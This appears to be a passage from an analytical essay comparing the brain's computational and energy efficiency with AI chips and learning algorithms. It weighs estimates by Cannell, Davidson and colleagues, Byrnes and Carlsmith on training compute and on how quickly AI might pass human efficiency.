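#### The reply

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) disputes each of the costs.

| Cost | Cannell | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing a bit reliably | About 1 eV | About 0.02 eV, because a machine can recover the rest |
| An 8-bit multiplication | Thousands of eV, using analogue signals | Less than 0.32 eV, using digital ones |
| Moving a bit | 10⁻¹⁹ joules per nanometre | No minimum |

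For example, a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever stops it can recover the energy used to set it moving. Light in a fibre and current in a superconductor come close to this in practice. So the energy requirements that Cannell lists are limits on a familiar kind of machine, and future engineers may build another kind.

Cannell answered that he had always meant conventional computers, the kind people know how to make, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. He considers optical parts too bulky for the short connections inside a chip, and superconducting parts impractical for the foreseeable future. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, might one day beat his limits, but hardly anyone works on them.

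The two estimates fit together once the yardstick is clear. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, Cannell's minimum for synapses is 1.6 watts, and the brain uses about 12 times that. His minimum of 10,000 eV per operation is itself about 55,000 times the Landauer cost of ten erasures, or 0.18 eV. Multiplying the two gives

12 × 55,000 = 660,000

which is close to Yudkowsky's half a million. Both sides could accept that number. They part over whether the 55,000 is room for improvement or a price that every practical computer has to pay.

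Two experts Carlsmith consulted differ in a similar way. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, the physicist Jess Riedel says the brain is very unlikely to compute anywhere near Landauer's limit, and notes that some biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*, Wolpert argues that an organ that uses so much energy has presumably evolved to use it well. Both can be right, because evolution may have done as well as possible with wet cells at 37 °C. Wolpert also reports that physicists mostly regard reversible computing as a non-starter, which supports Cannell's choice of yardstick.

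For the next decade or so, the practical limit matters more than Landauer's, but it may be looser than Cannell thinks. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that the efficiency of current chip technology could still improve 200-fold, from about 10¹³ FLOP per joule to 2 × 10¹⁵. That would make chips 40 times as efficient as the brain if the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but less efficient than the brain if it performs 10¹⁷.

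#### What would follow from an efficient brain?

Cannell cares about the answer because it affects how quickly AI could pull ahead of people. If the brain were six orders of magnitude short of the practical limit, hardware could still improve a millionfold after AI matched the brain. If the brain is already near that limit, any later gains from better chips would be small and slow.

Cannell (2023) developed this argument in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, and critics replied that someone could build a larger machine. A brain has to fit in a skull and run on food, but a data centre can use the output of a power station. One critic made a comparison with flight, where jets are faster than birds and carry passengers, even if birds use less energy per mile. Cannell accepted that energy would not be the main constraint on early human-level AI, although he expected it to become a growing share of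 the cost.

A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* raised the more basic objection that we first need an algorithm with the brain's abilities, and that knowing how efficient the hardware is doesn't give us one.

### How much computation does learning take?

Claims that AI could become far more efficient mostly assume that the gains will come from better learning. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could raise effective computation by about 13 orders of magnitude and chips by about 6. They describe their note as rough and say they are less confident in it than usual.

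They put the computation in a human lifetime at 10²⁴ FLOP. They projected that GPT-6, which had not yet appeared, would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, assuming that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If GPT-6's computations were as useful as a brain's, people would be learning with 100,000 times less computation, so software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude.

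That projection was too high for the models of 2026. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but developers rarely publish how much computation a model took. The hardware gives a rough ceiling. A 100-megawatt site of Rubin chips that ran at 40% of its 8-bit peak for 100 days would perform

0.4 × 7 × 10²⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ = 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

A site ten times as large would take more than a year to reach 10²⁹, and Rubin chips only began to arrive in quantity in 2026. Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶, is still the largest run with a good estimate. Ten times that is a generous guess for the largest run of 2026.

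| Training run | FLOP | Gap to a human lifetime | Total room on Forethought's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6, as projected | 10²⁹ | 5 orders of magnitude | 9–17, midpoint 13 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 | 7–15, midpoint 11 |
| Generous guess for 2026 | 5 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 | 8–16, midpoint 12 |

The total hardly changes because most of it does not come from the comparison with people. Davidson and colleagues add 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for ways learning could be better than a person's, citing a forthcoming analysis by Davidson. People spend little of their time on focused study, and much of what they see and hear teaches them nothing new. Evolution works without foresight, and the large differences in ability between people suggest that it did not produce the best design.

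Continuous study would account for one of those orders of magnitude. Someone who has studied for 20,000 hours by the age of 30 has spent about 8% of their life studying, so a learner that did nothing else could do the same amount in about a thirteenth of the time. The other 3 to 11 orders would have to come mainly from better data and better algorithms, and there is no existing learner to measure them against. The figure of 13 is therefore much weaker evidence than the gap of two or three orders between Grok 4 and a person.

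Even that smaller gap is based on the assumption that a FLOP in training is equivalent to a FLOP in a brain. Grok 4 gained knowledge that no single person has from some of its extra computation, but it lacks some skills that people learn in their first few years, such as how to pick up a cup.

#### Less data or less computation?

AI's need for data looks worse than its need for computation, partly because developers can trade one for the other. For most language models,

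training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Cannell estimates that people think at about 10 tokens a second, or 10 billion tokens in a lifetime. Training a network with 10¹⁴ parameters on that many tokens would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A network a hundredth of the size could train on a hundred times as much data with the same compute. Developers have plenty of text, and large models are expensive to run, so they train smaller networks on more data. The brain had to learn from less data with a larger network, since it can grow a great many synapses but gets only one lifetime of experience.

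A model trained on 1,000 times as much text as a person reads is not necessarily 1,000 times worse at using computation. But using more data to save computation helps only where data is plentiful.

Cannell went on to predict that human-level AI would need roughly as much training computation as GPT-4, which is commonly estimated to have used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 4 used about 25 times that. If he was right, a lack of training computation has not been the obstacle to human-level AI since 2023.

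### Byrnes and a much cheaper method

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects the gap in learning to close suddenly. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that has yet to be discovered. He thinks companies make up for this with enormous amounts of computation and engineering, which an AI that learned as the brain does would not need.

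Byrnes's evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It consists of about 100 million repeating units with much the same structure, and he regards it as a single learning method that starts out nearly blank. The instructions for building it have to fit in the human genome, which holds less than a gigabyte. Yet people have used this one design to farm, play chess and build rockets, none of which their ancestors evolved to do.

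Byrnes guesses that an AI of this kind could match a person on about one gaming graphics card, even for training, and would need 1,000 times less training computation than the language models of 2022. PaLM, a large model of that year, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so Byrnes's method would need around 2.5 × 10²¹. A card that sustained 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would do that much computation in ten months. That total is 400 times less than the usual estimate for a human lifetime. Spread over 30 years, it comes to less than 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s, below the range Carlsmith found plausible for the brain. Byrnes bases the guess on his own views about what the brain computes, and doesn't defend it in the essay.

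Byrnes responds to the objection that someone would have found such a method by now. He concedes that sudden, very profitable breakthroughs that could have come years earlier are rare, but gives a few examples, such as wheels on suitcases. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize, and argues that a proof can take a lot of work to find and still look simple afterwards. He expects language models to help in the search for a new method, but only in the way that other research tools such as Google do.

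Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* arranges AI's main discoveries as a family tree, from neural networks in the 1950s through deep learning to the chatbots of the 2020s, to consider where a new method for human-level AI would branch off. The method would very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. The later it branched off, the more of today's methods and experience would carry over, and the less reason there would be to expect a thousandfold gain in efficiency all at once.

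The cortex shows that a much better learner is possible, at least in its use of data, but not that the method is simple enough for a small team to find. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of what the cortex's layers do, and as Byrnes says, no simulation based on them does anything very useful yet.

### Applying the hardware gap to training

The inference that some forecasters draw from other technologies is a single multiplication. A human lifetime takes 10²⁴ FLOP, and Christiano's survey put engineered designs 2–3 orders of magnitude behind natural ones, so AI as capable as a person should need

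10²⁴ × (10² to 10³) = 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP

Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶, is in the middle of this range. If the inference were exact, developers would have had enough computation for human-level AI since about 2025.

Whether that was a success depends on which abilities count. AI models now do expert work in mathematics and software, but they have not yet shown that they can run a company for years or learn a trade by practising it.

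A success wouldn't prove much, because the plausible range is so wide. Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain puts a lifetime at 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP, and the compute requirement at 10²⁴ to 10²⁹. Developers passed the lower end of that requirement by 2022. If training runs grow about 3.6-fold a year, they will reach the upper end around 2029. Human-level AI at any time in those seven years would fit the inference.

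The multiplier is no more certain. The median gap for running devices was only about 1.5-fold in the revised comparison, which would make the requirement 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. PaLM's training compute exceeded that in 2022, but the model didn't come close to a person's abilities. The gaps for building things, a few hundredfold to a thousandfold, give about the right answer, but nobody had a good reason in advance to think that training a model is more like making a solar panel than running one.

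#### Why algorithms may be different

A trained model costs almost nothing to copy, so many copies can share the computation that went into training it. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, divided among a million working copies, comes to 10²¹ FLOP each, a thousandth of the computation a brain does in a human lifetime. So AI could learn far less efficiently than people and still use less training computation per worker.

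Better algorithms also spread without new factories or materials. Silicon cells took about 70 years to become nearly four times as efficient. By contrast, the computation needed to reach a given level of AI performance has recently fallen about threefold a year. At that rate a 100-fold gap closes in

log(100) / log(3) = 4.2 years

and a 1,000-fold gap in just over six. A ratio from Christiano's survey might describe aircraft or motors for decades, but it could be out of date for learning algorithms before a forecaster had finished using it.

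Learning in general also has no known limit like the physical limits that keep motors and long-distance fliers close to their biological counterparts in efficiency. Mathematicians can prove the fewest steps needed for a narrow task, such as sorting a list, but not for becoming a good engineer. So there is no particular reason for AI and the brain to converge.

AI also learns from what people have already worked out. Cannell describes training on human writing as a way of partly copying human minds, much as engineers train a small network to imitate the outputs of a large one. Solar panels, by contrast, are not made by copying leaves. Learning from people helps AI reach human abilities sooner than comparisons between separately developed technologies and organisms would suggest, but it may help less with surpassing those abilities.

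These differences mostly favour AI, but they don't guarantee that it will catch up with the brain. Cheap materials and copying don't help engineers who don't know what to build, as the artificial liver shows.

### Comparing tasks instead of organs

A fairer reference class for the brain would contain other cases of information processing. Carlsmith tried a version of this by taking a part of the brain whose job machines can already do, measuring the computation the machines use, and scaling it up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec had done the same in 1988, starting from the retina, and arrived at 10¹³ operations per second. Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight than those based on neurons and synapses, because researchers don't fully know what the visual cortex does, and the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain.

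The same cases can also be compared by energy. The figures below are only rough, and the engineered system usually does a narrower job.

| Task | Biological energy or power | Engineered energy or power | Engineered design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two five-digit numbers | 100 joules, for 5 seconds of a whole brain | Under a billionth of a joule | Over 100 billion times better |
| Labelling a picture | 0.3 joules, if a tenth of the brain works for 0.15 seconds | 0.0014 joules, for 10¹⁰ FLOP on Rubin | About 200 times better |
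| The retina's processing | 3–100 milliwatts | 0.14 milliwatts, for Moravec's billion operations a second | 20–700 times better |
| Steering a very small flier | Perhaps 20 microwatts, for a bee's brain | 64 milliwatts, for one palm-sized drone's network | About 3,000 times worse |

The retina comparison could easily reverse, because some recent neural-network models of the retina need much more computation than Moravec assumed. At 1,000 times his estimate, the chip would use 140 milliwatts, more than the retina does. A label is also only a small part of what someone sees in a picture.

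The bee's lead is probably larger than the table suggests, since it can find flowers several kilometres away and return to its hive, while the drone's network only follows a path and avoids obstacles. But engineers can also solve navigation without a clever brain. A satellite receiver uses tens of milliwatts and can find its position to within a few metres almost anywhere outdoors, because it uses signals from satellites that other people have put into orbit. Like dialysis, this approach relies on outside resources instead of matching the organ's efficiency.

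Bat sonar shows that an efficiency comparison can depend on which part of a task is measured. A bat finds its distance from a moth by timing the echo of its own call. Engineers do this by comparing the echo with a stored copy of the call, which is the best way to detect a known signal in random noise. For two ears and 200 calls a second, that takes about 200 million FLOP/s, which would use less than a tenth of a milliwatt at Rubin's efficiency. A bat's brain uses several milliwatts. But it also picks out the moth from leaves and branches, predicts where the moth will go and steers flapping wings to meet it, and no sonar-guided drone does all of that on a bat's power.

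Yudkowsky used a similar example against Moravec. He wrote that if enough hardware were all it took to match biology, supercomputers should have come closer to the vision and agility of spiders. Researchers had far more computing power than a spider's brain, but they still lacked the right program.

These ratios range from machines being 100 billion times better to thousands of times worse, a much wider spread than for devices. Machines do best on tasks with a short, exact method, and worst where an animal combines many skills in a tiny body. Most human work falls in between, so no single ratio would predict how much computation it needs. The list also leaves out learning. The bee's and the bat's abilities come largely from evolution, and a fair comparison would have to include that evolutionary search.

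### Will AI pass, approach or fall short of the brain?

The case that AI will pass the brain is strongest for the amount of computation each needs. The 500-fold gap between Grok 4 and the brain would close in about six years if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, and no known limit would prevent further improvement after that. The brain must also grow from a small genome, run on slow cells and learn everything again in each generation, and software has none of these handicaps. But the trend in algorithms covers only a few years, and it could slow or end once researchers have found the easier improvements.

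Cannell's view that AI will approach the brain and then slow down is more plausible for energy per operation than for algorithms, because chips probably have less room left to improve. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, current technology can make chips much more energy-efficient than the brain. At 10¹⁷, chips may need a new technology to match it. Machines could also become more brain-like as they improve, for instance by keeping memory and arithmetic in the same place.

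AI could need more experience than the brain for a long time, which would matter most in jobs where experience is scarce. AI is less likely to remain behind in computation itself, because progress would have to stop while AI was still hundreds of times behind.

This makes the brain's 10²⁴ FLOP more useful to a forecaster as a sign of what is possible than as an estimate of what engineers will need. If the figure is roughly right, some method can produce a capable mind with that much computation, given a good enough starting design. A run of that size now takes 400 Rubin chips about four days, so thousands of organisations could afford one, but none of them yet knows how to get human-level ability from it.
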